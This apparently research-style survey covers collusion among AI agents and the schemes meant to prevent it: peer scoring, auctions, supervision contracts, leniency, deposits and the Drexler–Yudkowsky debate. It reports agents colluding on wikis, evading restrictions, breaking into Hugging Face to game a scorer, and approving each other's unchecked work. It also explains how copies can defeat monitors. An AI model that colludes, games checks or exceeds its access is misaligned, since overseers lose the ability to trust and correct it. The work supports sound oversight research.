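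Two agents who follow causal decision theory leave with $1,000 each, while two who follow functional decision theory leave with $1,000,000 each. The standard defence of causal decision theory, made about an equivalent puzzle called Newcomb's problem, is that the set-up rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards people for what they do, however they come to do it. Many game theorists side with the causal view, and Binmore calls the argument for cooperating the "Symmetry Fallacy". The economist Peter Hammond (2008) uses the term "quasi-magical" thinking for acting as if one's choice affected other people's, without believing that it does. Standard game theory excludes such thinking, but he finds that it can sustain cooperation among many identical players.

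The case for cooperating is weaker when the agents are similar but not identical, like a worker and a monitor with different instructions. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that two realistic agents that follow the usual version of functional decision theory do not reliably cooperate, although agents that follow an evidential version do.

A company mostly needs to know how its models will behave, and training can change that. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on a game between two copies of the model. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 and the other lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator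 averages −0.07 points and a defector 1.07, so training reinforces defection, even though the group's average would be higher if everyone cooperated.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, it said yes 18 times out of 20, whereas it never did before training. Two models without this training, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples. The size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown, because the experimenters chose an artificial set-up that would produce it with few resources.

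How training assigns credit may therefore matter more than the philosophy. Copies rewarded for beating each other will tend to act as separate agents, so equilibrium is a reasonable test. If the developer instead rewards the group's total, training favours whatever policy is best for all the copies together.

This matters for safety because copies that treat their choices as linked have little reason to betray one another, and there is no established way to make a model treat its copy as a stranger. But copies that want to collude still need the means. A company can restrict their messages to prevent plans that depend on sharing new information, and deny them a common clock to make joint actions harder to time. It can also restart an offline copy from a saved state and test it repeatedly. When copies agree, it can count their reports as one opinion.

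### Peer scores with one policy

In the two-type example of Bergemann and colleagues, half of all changes are flawed, and one of the two monitors notices each flaw. A monitor should report L if it notices a flaw and H if it doesn't. Each monitor scores 7/9 if both report H and −1 if both report L. If the reports differ, the monitor that reported L scores 1 and the other scores 1/9.

Honest monitors average 2/3. If both always report H, they get 7/9 every time. Separate agents would not keep reporting H, because either could switch to L and score 1. Two copies with a single policy can't switch separately, so if they switched, both would report L and score −1. They therefore stay with H, and the company approves every change, including the flawed half, which lowers its payoff from 1 to 1/2.

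Raising the multiplier Λ, which the company uses to outweigh private aims, does not help because it also multiplies the 1/9 that each copy gains by always reporting H.

However, a monitor that has just seen a flaw scores 1 for reporting it honestly and 7/9 for keeping quiet. Always reporting H still gives the copies a higher score on average, because each notices nothing three times out of four. The scheme therefore fails if copies follow the rule that scores best over many changes, which training on their total score would encourage. It could still work if each copy chose its report after seeing each change.

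The company can remove the advantage by including test changes that it already knows to be flawed or not. Suppose Λ is 9, so always reporting H gains each copy 1 point per change. If one change in ten is a test and half of the tests are flawed, a 20-point penalty for missing a flawed test cancels the gain on average. This works however closely the copies' choices are linked, because the company checks their reports against the known answers rather than against each other.

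Comparing reports across many tasks is less reliable when the monitors are copies, because the simple multi-task scheme also rewards shared habits, such as complaining about long changes. If half the changes are long, copies with that habit match every time on the same change and half the time on different changes. They earn 0.5 without coordinating, compared with 0.08 for honest monitors in the design example.

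A shared policy rules out one bad equilibrium of the two-type scheme, in which one monitor always reports H and the other always reports L. Copies can't take on these different roles unless something distinguishes them.

### One bidder with several names

In the auction for a single check, the monitors' costs were 2, 5 and 9. The two monitors with the lowest costs could raise the payment from 5 to 9 by agreeing that the one with a cost of 5 would bid 9. If those two were copies that care about their combined gain, they would have a reason to do this. Copies can have different costs if, for instance, one already has the relevant files open.

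Such copies don't need an agreement or a way to share the extra 4. The usual argument for honest bids fails here because it assumes the second monitor doesn't care what the first one receives.

Economists studied a closely related problem when auctions moved online. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analysed bidders who enter under several names, for example with several email addresses. The paper describes this as a very restricted kind of collusion, and it is easier than ordinary collusion because it needs only one person.

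Their main example also works with computing time. Suppose the company auctions two hours of it under the VCG rule, which charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. Agent A values each hour at 7. Agent B needs both hours and values the pair at 12. A wins both hours and pays 12. If A instead enters under two names that each want one hour, each name pays 5, because the other bidders would get a total value of 12 without it and 7 with it, so A pays only 10 for the same two hours.

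Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most while ensuring that bidders gain nothing by using false names. To see why with the numbers above, suppose two real bidders want one hour each and value it at 7. Together they outbid B, so they must win. Either would still have won with a bid just above 5, so the auction can't charge either of them more than about 5. A single bidder that values each hour at 7 could pose as those two, so the auction can't charge it more than about 10 for both hours. But then a bidder that values each hour at 5.5 could claim to value it at 7, win both hours for about 10 and gain about 1, although B values them more.

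VCG is safe from false names in some settings, such as auctions of identical goods in which no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. The problem arises here because B has no use for a single hour.

*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies buyers of work, which is closer to the company's position. Suppose one monitor can do a job at a cost of 2 and its only rival would charge 10. VCG pays the first monitor 10. If the first monitor pretends to be two, each doing half the job at a cost of 1, VCG pays each 9, or 18 in total.

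To prevent this, Iwasaki and colleagues double a team's total bid for every member beyond the first when comparing bids. The two invented monitors then receive 4 each, so splitting no longer pays. But a genuine team of two with a total cost of 6 now loses to a single monitor with a cost of 10. In the worst case, the buyer overpays by a factor that doubles with every potential seller, and they prove that no rule that prevents this trick can do better by more than a constant factor. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a similar result for auctions that sell items. Under reasonable conditions, with m items, no auction immune to false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is under 10% for 20 items.

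A company that starts its own copies knows which agents share a model and can treat them as a single bidder. In the auction for one check, this removes the reason to inflate the second bid, but the price is still 9 because the pair's only rival has a cost of 9. To lower the price, the company would have to bring in another competitor. In an open market, where agents come from other firms, the company may not know which ones are copies of the same model.

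### When agreement looks like honesty

The coupled rewards of Bergemann and colleagues penalise disagreement between two workers, so they do not correct a bias that two copies share. If both copies prefer θ + 1, both choose θ + 1 whatever the value of η in the penalty, and the company loses 2, the same as with no mechanism. With biases of 1 and −1, a penalty with η = 0.1 cut the loss from 2 to 0.02.

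The company would also draw the wrong conclusion from the copies' agreement. The scheme assumes that the two workers' biases point in opposite directions unless both are zero, so the company would take perfect agreement to mean that neither copy is biased, even though the scheme has done nothing to correct the bias they share.

The company might try to create opposition by giving the copies opposite instructions. Suppose both have a bias of 0.3, and the company tells one to lean 1 higher and the other to lean 1 lower, so their biases become 1.3 and −0.7. In equilibrium, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, so the penalty removes most of the difference that the instructions created but none of the shared bias of 0.3. The company can't detect a shared bias from disagreement between the copies, so it needs an outside reference, such as a few cases where it knows θ.

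### Labels and volunteers

Copies may also collide when they ought to spread out. In the earlier example, two monitors could each review a file worth 10 or a file worth 4, and a second review of the same file added nothing. Suppose they are copies with the same prompt and no way to tell themselves apart. Each reviews the first file with some probability p, so the expected value is

10p² + 4(1 − p)² + 14 × 2p(1 − p) = 4 + 20p − 14p²

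The expected total is highest when each copy picks the first file with probability p = 5/7. It is then about 11.1 out of a possible 14, and the copies still pick the same file 59% of the time. No reward rule can do better, because the limit comes from the copies having no way to divide the files between them, not from their aims. Labelling them monitor 1 and monitor 2, and telling monitor 1 to take the first file and monitor 2 the second, restores the full 14.

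Labels can make collusion easier too. Labeled copies can agree that one will always report H and the other L, or that one will bid and the other hold back. A company might therefore want to label copies when they divide up work and remove the labels when it compares their reports.

Linked choices can be a real advantage when somebody has to volunteer. In the volunteer's dilemma, each of n monitors gained 10 if at least one checked a risky change, and each that checked it lost 1. With 20 separate monitors, nobody checked 8.9% of the time. Copies that treat their choices as linked would instead pick the probability q of skipping that gives each of them the most on average, which is where

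qⁿ⁻¹ = 1/(10n)

With 20 copies, each checks 24% of the time, and the change goes unchecked only 0.4% of the time. With 100 copies, it goes unchecked about 0.1% of the time, whereas separate monitors got worse as their number grew. On average, 20 copies would make nearly five checks per change, while a single assigned monitor would make one, so this is mostly useful when the company can't assign the work. A company may therefore want copies to see themselves as one agent when they volunteer, but as separate agents when they score one another.

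### Shared mistakes

Copies can fail together without any incentive to do so. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of flaws. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a flaw with probability

0.04 + 0.16ρ

If a flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 and each monitor has a 20% chance of missing it, the expected loss after two reviews is 40 when the monitors' misses are independent. It rises to 120 if the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5. If the monitors always miss the same flaws, the expected loss is 200, the same as after one review.

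Some indirect evidence suggests that ρ is well above zero for copies. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ballestero and colleagues that two copies of a model match each other's answers in coordination games far more often than two people do. Khullar and colleagues cite Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found that models also prefer the output of other models in the same family. These findings concern agreement and favouritism rather than missed flaws. A company can measure ρ directly by giving both monitors the same planted faults and counting how often both miss the same one.

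Monitors also judge actions they have just taken more leniently. Khullar and colleagues call this *self-attribution bias* and found it in all ten models they tested, though not in every setting. In one test, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and then rated whether the fixes were correct. When a model rated its own fix in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response, with ratings rising most for faulty fixes.

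In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code written in response to planted malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it appeared in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared as the model's own earlier action. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

This evidence against using copies as monitors is weaker than it may seem. The 0.99 came from a model judging its own work, so a copy in a fresh conversation can be a good reviewer. These tests don't rule out shared blind spots, though, because an average over many fixes can hide a kind of flaw that every copy misses.

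### Do more copies collude more?

Tan and colleagues measured how collusion changes with the number of copies. Two incidents in 2026 prompted the study, in which AI agents exchanged information against their developers' intentions through a software package store and a public wiki that they could all write to.

In the game, the copies take a four-question quiz with made-up numerical answers, and each copy's notes contain two of the answers. The copies can all read and edit a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using other participants' answers, and doesn't mention that the other participants are copies. To cheat, one copy has to post an answer and another has to guess the page's title. A meeting place that people or programs both choose without communicating is called a *Schelling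 point*, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that a copy gets right after reading them on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, it rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Tan and colleagues calculate the rate per missing answer, so it does not rise just because a larger group has more opportunities to collude.

Most of this growth follows from simple probability. Suppose each copy that knows an answer has a 10% chance of having posted it under the title that another copy tries. The second copy then finds the answer 10% of the time when one copy knows it and 57% of the time when eight do. Copies of a model pick similar titles, and Qwen3-8B used the question's own wording 51% of the time. It almost always used the answers it found. With this calculation, Tan and colleagues predicted the collusion rates of groups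 of up to 16 from pairs alone, with a typical error of 1 to 2 points.

In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, partly because some copies followed the example of others. In pairs, copies of Gemma 3 27B that had read a page before they first held an answer posted that answer 20% of the time. This rose to 63% when the experimenters showed them a page full of other copies' notes from a 64-copy game. So a company that tests its agents in pairs could underestimate how much a hundred of them will collude.

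The collusion rate varied widely between models. With 128 copies, it was 13% for Qwen3-32B and 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Across 14 models with 16 copies each, more capable models did not collude more. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the prompt prohibited it, but did so 55% of the time when Tan and colleagues removed the rule. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded with or without the rule. The rule reduced collusion in eight of the 14 models, but Gemma still colluded 73% of the time.

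None of these copies was checking another's work, and the offence was sharing quiz answers. The largest groups used only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the growth with group size may not carry over to the strongest models. It was also harder for agents to meet on the wiki than in the real incidents, where they had listings to browse.

### Is it better to mix models?

Mixing models reduced collusion in this game. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma 64%, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy did so only 5.4% of the time. A random pair from an even mix matches 26% of the time, compared with an average of 47% across the two single-model groups. Copies of each model found answers mainly on pages written by other copies of the same model, so a mixed group behaved like two smaller groups.

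Mixing models helped only modestly. A group of eight Qwen and eight Gemma copies had a collusion rate 6 percentage points below the average of the rates for 16 Qwen copies (62%) and 16 Gemma copies (73%). That made the mix no better than Qwen alone, so a company would have gained almost nothing by replacing half its Qwen copies with Gemma. Switching entirely to Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have nearly eliminated the collusion.

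The case for a second model is stronger for catching mistakes, and that model doesn't have to be as good as the first. Suppose the company's usual monitor catches 80% of flaws and a different model catches only 60%. If their misses are independent, 8% of flaws get past both. Two copies of the better monitor let more than 8% through if the correlation between their misses is above 0.25. But different models may also miss the same flaws if they learned from much the same text, so the company should test pairs of monitors together instead of assuming that their misses are independent.

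Mixing different models helps less with the schemes that depend on incentives. Coupled rewards need opposing biases, and two different models could easily be biased in the same direction. In the auction, another model would lower the price only if its cost were below 9 and it bid competitively. Different models can also learn to cooperate.

Using one model also has practical advantages. The company needs to study only one set of habits, and every check provides evidence about all the copies. If each of 100 copies sabotages 5% of its changes, and a check always detects sabotage in the change it covers, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one case on the first day. The company then knows that all 100 copies have the problem. If instead a single worker runs on a different, malicious model, the company checks that worker only one day in five.

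But the company has to be able to act on what it finds. It can easily withdraw one bad worker out of 100. If every worker and monitor runs on the same model, withdrawing that model stops all the work, and the company may be tempted to explain the evidence away. A reasonable compromise is to use copies for most of the work, since their shared habits make them easier to test, and a different model for at least some of the checking.

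## Can a mechanism be made to withstand collusion?

A monitor that runs on a different model from the worker has less reason to protect it, but the worker can still offer the monitor a *side payment*, which is anything of value that one agent gives another outside the mechanism, such as a bribe or a returned favour. A mechanism is *collusion-proof* if no group of agents would gain from a joint deviation that it could carry out. Economists have looked for such mechanisms since the 1980s, mostly with corrupt inspectors and price-fixing firms in mind.

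### Outbidding the worker

The standard model comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). A principal hires a worker and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal does. In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the principal can see every payment, it can get honest reports with a fixed wage, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. This fails if the worker can pay the engineer secretly, because the engineer earns nothing extra for reporting faults and even a small bribe makes hiding them worthwhile. In Tirole's most extreme case, where the principal never learns the true quality, the supervisor is worthless to the principal.

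The principal can prevent collusion more easily if the supervisor can't invent faults and if side payments lose value in transfer. Suppose a report of careless work costs the worker 10. The worker would pay up to 10 to prevent it. If half of any side payment is lost, the supervisor receives at most 5, so the principal can match the bribe by paying the supervisor 5 per report. If nothing is lost, the principal has to pay 10.

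This complicates the earlier advice on penalties. Raising the worker's penalty from 10 to 100 lets the company make fewer checks, but it also raises the reward the monitor needs from 5 to 50. The company pays the reward only when a monitor reports something, so the higher amount may still be affordable if careless work is rare.

Tirole argues that most hidden payments are favours, because money is too easy to trace. For example, defence contractors later hire the officials who supervised them, and can always say that they wanted the talent. Agents that take turns as worker and monitor can trade favours efficiently. A monitor that hides a worker's flaw gives up its reward of 5, but avoids a penalty of 10 if the worker later hides a flaw for it. If the worker can be relied on to return the favour, the monitor gains on average by hiding the flaw whenever the chance of the two meeting again in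 opposite roles is above one half.

The company can therefore make collusion harder by rarely pairing the same agents twice, or by never letting workers check the agents that monitor them. Tirole sees the same logic in the use of outside consultants, the rotation of civil servants between posts, and the anonymity of journal referees.

### False accusations and extortion

A monitor that earns 5 for each report has a reason to accuse careful workers too. Suppose the company discovers a false accusation with probability 0.2, and then cancels the reward and imposes a penalty. A false accusation earns the monitor an expected reward of 4, so the penalty must be at least 20 to make lying unprofitable. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) points out that this limits how far a principal can fight bribery by paying for accusations, because if the reward is large enough, the monitor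 does best to accuse everyone.

The monitor can also threaten to accuse a careful worker unless the worker pays. This threat isn't credible if the monitor would lose by carrying it out, but a monitor that deals with many workers might carry it out once to make the others believe its threats. If it can extract the same payment from careful and careless workers, monitoring no longer deters careless work.

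Requiring evidence for complaints deals with both threats and bribes. If the company accepts a complaint only with a failing test attached, a monitor can still hide a real flaw but can't invent one. A careful worker can then ignore threats of a false complaint, and the company only has to pay the monitor more for reporting a flaw than the worker would pay to keep it hidden.

A monitor judging designs may have no evidence to attach, so the company can limit its discretion. Tirole notes that organisations often let a supervisor divide a fixed reward among workers but not decide its size. Similarly, the company could require a monitor to name the two weakest designs in every ten. The monitor could then not clear everyone in return for favours, but it could still protect a favourite at another worker's expense.

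### Bargaining without knowing the other side

A worker that wants to bribe a monitor has to guess what the monitor would accept. Suppose the monitor's silence is worth 10 to the worker, and the monitor loses either 2 or 8 by taking a bribe, with equal probability. Only the monitor knows which. An offer just above 8 always succeeds and gains the worker about 2. An offer just above 2 gains the worker about 8 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of about 4. The worker therefore makes the low offer, and half the deals fail even though both sides could have gained from them.

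*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) built a theory of collusion-proof contracts on this kind of friction. The principal designs a contract knowing that the agents can talk and make side deals, but that each still has private information the other lacks. According to Che and Kim, Laffont and Martimort showed that in procurement and public-goods settings the principal can make its best mechanism collusion-proof without reducing its own payoff, provided the agents' types are uncorrelated.

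The result is less favourable when types are correlated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that the principal again loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that leave no side deal worth making, because it can write the effect of any side deal into its own rules. But the best of these mechanisms is less efficient than what the principal could achieve if the agents didn't collude.

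This is a problem for peer prediction, which relies on correlation between what monitors see. Scoring each monitor against another also gives the two something to trade, and a larger multiplier Λ makes the trade more valuable. The friction may also be weaker between AI agents than between people, who can't show each other their thoughts, because two agents with access to the same logs may be able to read each other's instructions.

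### Paying monitors secretly and unequally

If uncertainty makes bribery harder, a principal can try to create some. In Ortner and Chassang's model, a monitor loses its pay w if the principal catches it in a false report, which happens with probability q. It therefore accepts any bribe above qw. The worker gains π from misconduct, and the bribe uses up that gain once qw reaches π, so equal pay for all monitors has to be at least

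w = π/q

Suppose a worker gains 2 from carelessness and loses 10 if reported, and q is 0.2. Each monitor then needs pay of 10. Now suppose the company secretly pays 10 to one monitor in five and nothing to the others. If the worker offers slightly more than 2, every monitor will accept, but the bribe uses up the worker's gain. If it offers almost nothing, four monitors in five will accept, but the one-in-five chance of losing 10 is an average loss of 2. The worker therefore gains nothing from carelessness either way, even though average pay has fallen from 10 to 2.

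Spreading the higher pay over a range of levels works even better. The cheapest distribution that deters the worker costs an average of

(π/q) × [1 − ((k − π)/π) × log(k/(k − π))]

where k is the worker's penalty. In the example this comes to about 1.07. Ortner and Chassang show that secret variation saves more than half the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain.

The company could vary scrutiny instead of pay. It could give every monitor something worth 10 to lose, recheck 20% of the reports from a secretly chosen fifth of the monitors, and recheck none from the rest. It would then recheck 4% of all reports, compared with 20% if it scrutinized all monitors equally. Ortner and Chassang prefer this version for people because it treats honest monitors alike. They compare it to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors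 who offered them bribes. A company could similarly mix in decoy monitors that report any bribe they are offered.

The model assumes that monitors see misconduct without effort, but a monitor with nothing at stake has no reason to read the code, so the company would still need planted faults. The mechanism also requires that monitors can't prove what they stand to lose. Ortner and Chassang find that signalling can't reveal this completely, because a monitor with little to lose would rather pretend to have a lot to lose and demand a larger bribe. That protection is weaker if an agent can show its actual instructions.

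Secret variation can also backfire when monitors differ in how willing they are to take bribes. If most are very reluctant and only a few are nearly willing, equal treatment is best, because the worker gains more accomplices from the monitors whose stakes are lowered than it loses from those whose stakes are raised. Ortner and Chassang show that some variation is sure to help if, under equal pay, the worker's best bribe is at most half the penalty the worker faces.

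The company can't judge such a change by the number of flaws reported, since fewer reports could mean less misconduct or more bribery. It can learn more by comparing monitors at the same moment. Suppose most have medium stakes and a few have low or high stakes that average to the same amount. If the low and high groups together report more flaws than the medium group, a little more variation will reduce misconduct. This works because workers can't tell the groups apart and so treat them alike.

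None of this helps against copies that care about their combined payoff, since they don't need to negotiate a price. In the example, a worker would gain 2 from carelessness and a copy that covered for it would lose 0.4 on average, so the pair would be better off. Equal pay of 10 would at least have cancelled the gain.

### Immunity for the first to confess

Competition authorities instead set conspirators against one another by offering immunity to the first that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European cartel of truck makers. The European Commission fined the cartel €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed it, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

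Suppose two agents cover for each other, which is worth 2 to each if neither confesses. An agent that confesses alone gets 0, and one whose partner confesses loses 10. If an agent thinks its partner will confess with probability x, staying silent is worth

2(1 − x) − 10x

This is negative once x exceeds one sixth, so a little distrust is enough to start a race to confess. But if each trusts the other, silence remains an equilibrium. Immunity alone doesn't remove that equilibrium, but a reward of more than 2 for the first to confess does. Copies of one model may have unusually good reason to trust each other, since each can predict the other's choice from its own.

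Agents could exploit the reward for confessing by taking turns to collude and confess. Idowu and colleagues cite this danger from Banerjee's 2023 proposal on pricing algorithms. Two agents can't profit this way if the reward is smaller than the partner's penalty and confessing cancels the gains from collusion. Banerjee's rule guarantees revenue to the first firm that cuts its price, but only if the others then try to punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, the guarantee makes firms compete at once, so nobody has to pay it.

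Fear of punishment can also keep an informer quiet. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a worker that threatens to retaliate against anyone who reports it. If the principal acts only after a report, its action reveals the informer, so the principal has to make its actions weaker evidence of a report. Random checks do this well. If 15 of the company's 20 daily checks are random and five follow reports, three quarters of the checks aren't prompted by a report, and a worker that is checked can't be sure anyone reported it.

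### Deposits that pay informers

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying informers out of the deposits of the agents they report. The scheme is for embodied agents, meaning AI systems that control robots or vehicles. Every agent pays an honesty deposit on joining, and the first colluder to submit a valid report before the plan does damage receives the other colluders' deposits. An informer must also put down a separate deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't go on to behave as it reported. Cryptographic signatures hide the informer's identity, and a program on a blockchain handles the money.

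The deposit D has to be large enough for informing to beat collusion. In the worst case, n colluders take over all M tasks, each of which yields a profit of u. Each colluder then earns Mu/n, and an informer would collect n − 1 deposits, so the condition is

(n − 1)D ≥ Mu/n

This condition is hardest to meet with two colluders, when the deposit D must be at least Mu/2. If the company's 100 agents each earned 1 for their daily change, each would have to deposit 50, or fifty days' earnings. Smaller deposits can deter larger conspiracies, because the reward for betrayal grows with the number of colluders.

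Liu and colleagues tested the scheme with ten simulated agents that earned 100 per task. With the models at their least random setting, all agents colluded when there was no deposit. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding completely at a deposit of 1,000, and DeepSeek V3.2 at 2,000. At the most random setting, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero in all three models tested.

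Removing parts of the scheme weakened it. With a deposit of 1,000, removing informers' anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. With a deposit of 500, removing their reward raised ChatGPT 5.4's rate from 53% to 67%. Without the reward, DeepSeek also colluded more at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. A larger penalty should never make collusion more attractive, so the models were probably not just calculating their payoffs.

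In a physical test, two robot arms competed for blocks while a robot car patrolled. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits for obstructing the other arm, and the car invited both arms to bid for its help. When the prompts described the scheme's deposits and rewards, the agents said they would not collude, and some offered to inform on others.

These results show that current models often respond to a clear description of the payoffs. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee, because for 1,000 tasks at 100 each the formula requires a deposit of up to 50,000, and the deposits that worked were all far smaller. In the main simulations of valid reports, the experimenters assigned one agent to inform, so those runs show that a report restores normal performance but not whether an agent would choose to make one.

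The informer's anonymity can also fail. Colluders can demand deposits of their own from one another and keep those of anyone who informs. Liu and colleagues rely on secrecy to prevent this, but in a conspiracy of two, the agent that didn't inform knows who did. And since the scheme only moves deposits from other colluders to the informer, copies that care about their combined payoff have nothing to gain by informing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may be less effective against agents that aren't rational or that can coordinate outside it.

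### What does not carry over from people

Idowu and colleagues match human anti-collusion measures, namely fines, leniency, audits, market rules and staff rotation, with AI equivalents. Their paper is a conceptual survey and doesn't test these together. One study they cite, by Chica and colleagues, supports penalties in training. Simple pricing algorithms colluded less as the penalty for high prices rose, and almost stopped colluding when it was large.

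Collusion is harder to attribute among AI agents than among humans. An investigator can often prove a human cartel from emails or minutes of meetings. Two AI agents may act alike because they made a deal or because they learned from the same data, and penalizing the second kind of similarity would also punish useful cooperation. The agents may not represent what they are doing as collusion, in which case they have nothing to confess. If one does confess, its account may be a summary that nobody can verify.

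Penalties also require an agent that persists and can be identified. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that changes 1% of a banned model's parameters and releases it under a new name with a clean record. A company that runs its own agents can track which weights each one uses, so this is mainly a problem in open markets, where it makes more sense to take deposits from the firms that own the agents than from the agents themselves. But even inside one company, a fine may do little to deter a session that keeps nothing when it ends.

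The remedies can also interfere with one another. Restricting messages makes it harder for agents to agree on a plan, but it can stop an agent from reporting one.

### Would very capable systems collude anyway?

All these schemes assume that the principal stays in control of the rewards. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption would hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

Eric Drexler, a researcher who favours building AI safety from many limited systems, argues that collusion is avoidable. Collusion is easiest among a few similar agents that talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. A designer can reverse each of those conditions by using many different systems, giving them opposed roles such as proposer and critic, limiting what they can tell each other, and having them answer each question without memory of the last.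 These choices also tend to improve the answers, so a designer may have reason to make them anyway. Drexler claims only that some such arrangements work, so he thinks examples of others failing don't refute him.

The argument is strongest when one honest critic can expose a plot. If each of 20 critics would join with probability 0.9 and they decide independently, all 20 join only 12% of the time. If they all reason alike, all 20 join 90% of the time. Drexler accepts that copies might collude.

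Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that if 20 very intelligent systems can all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do so that the designer missed. He and Soares, MIRI's president, develop the point in "What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?", a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a chest of treasure, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. They also say that models can already pass each other hidden messages, even when developers trained them separately, and that a monitor clever enough to understand the other models' tricks may also be able to collude with them.

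The reward needed to make a conspirator inform rises as a report becomes less likely to stop the plot. Suppose 20 systems could seize something worth G and share it equally, and would certainly succeed if nobody informed. Each would get 5% of G, so if a report would always stop the plot, the principal would need to promise an informer only slightly more than that. If the plot would still succeed 90% of the time after a report, the principal could pay only one time in ten and would have to promise more than half of G. If a report could not stop the plot at all, the principal could never pay, so no promise would be large enough.

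Yudkowsky agrees with Drexler that some possible set of superintelligent systems would betray one another, and that designers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating. He doubts that those weak systems could protect the world from stronger ones that come later. Drexler thinks that systems confined to narrow tasks, such as engineering design or testing one another's plans, could provide that protection.

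They therefore disagree about whether limits on a system's role, memory and communication can still hold when the system is capable enough for the most important work. A plot stays risky, and an informer can expect a reward, as long as the limits hold. If they fail, the agents are no longer playing the game the designer analysed, so a proof that it is collusion-proof offers no protection. The real incidents behind the study by Tan and colleagues show that limits on agents' communication can already fail by accident. But those agents couldn't take control of their own rewards, and the argument about superintelligent systems depends on whether such systems could.

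## Do AI agents that check one another collude in experiments?

In mid-June 2026, AI agents working on a web-search task began sharing answers on an obscure German wiki. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The task allowed them only to read the internet, but they found a way to use that access to write to it. They asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways to get around their restrictions. Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and the company has since acknowledged the incident.

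*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case that followed in July. Agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test used a package repository to exchange messages and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation found that they did this to get the test's scoring program to mark tasks that nobody could solve as passed.

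Both groups consisted of workers evading a check. To find out what monitors do, researchers have given agents the job of checking one another.

### Two agents that approve each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed the basic test in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. As Luo and colleagues describe it, two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes a task, such as analysing code or extracting a record, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000 characters, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

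The reward favours accepting the other agent's work. An agent gets 10 points if it judges the other's work correctly, and 10 more if the other judges its work correctly. About 87% of the work is correct, so without using the log, an agent earns an average of 8.7 points for its verdict by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes itself a private note.

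Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. They usually rejected at first, then reinterpreted the rule. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first broke it, according to a language model that classified the notes. Stronger models did not collude less. On a set of ten task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14%.

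"Collusion" may be a harsh word for this, because the prompt told agents to maximise their reward while obeying a rule that made the reward almost unobtainable, and most of the work they accepted was correct. But they also stopped catching most of the bad work. When Luo and colleagues ran the test with Qwen3.6-27B, 13% of the work was wrong, and the agents accepted about four in five of the faulty pieces (10.5% of all verdicts).

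### What stops it once it has started

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) looked for ways to end the behaviour. The experiment used three models and a shorter version of the game with only code-analysis tasks. Cahyono saved the history of 45 pairs of agents, 15 per model, just after each pair had jointly accepted unverified work for the second time. Each pair then continued from that point under various conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The figures below are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

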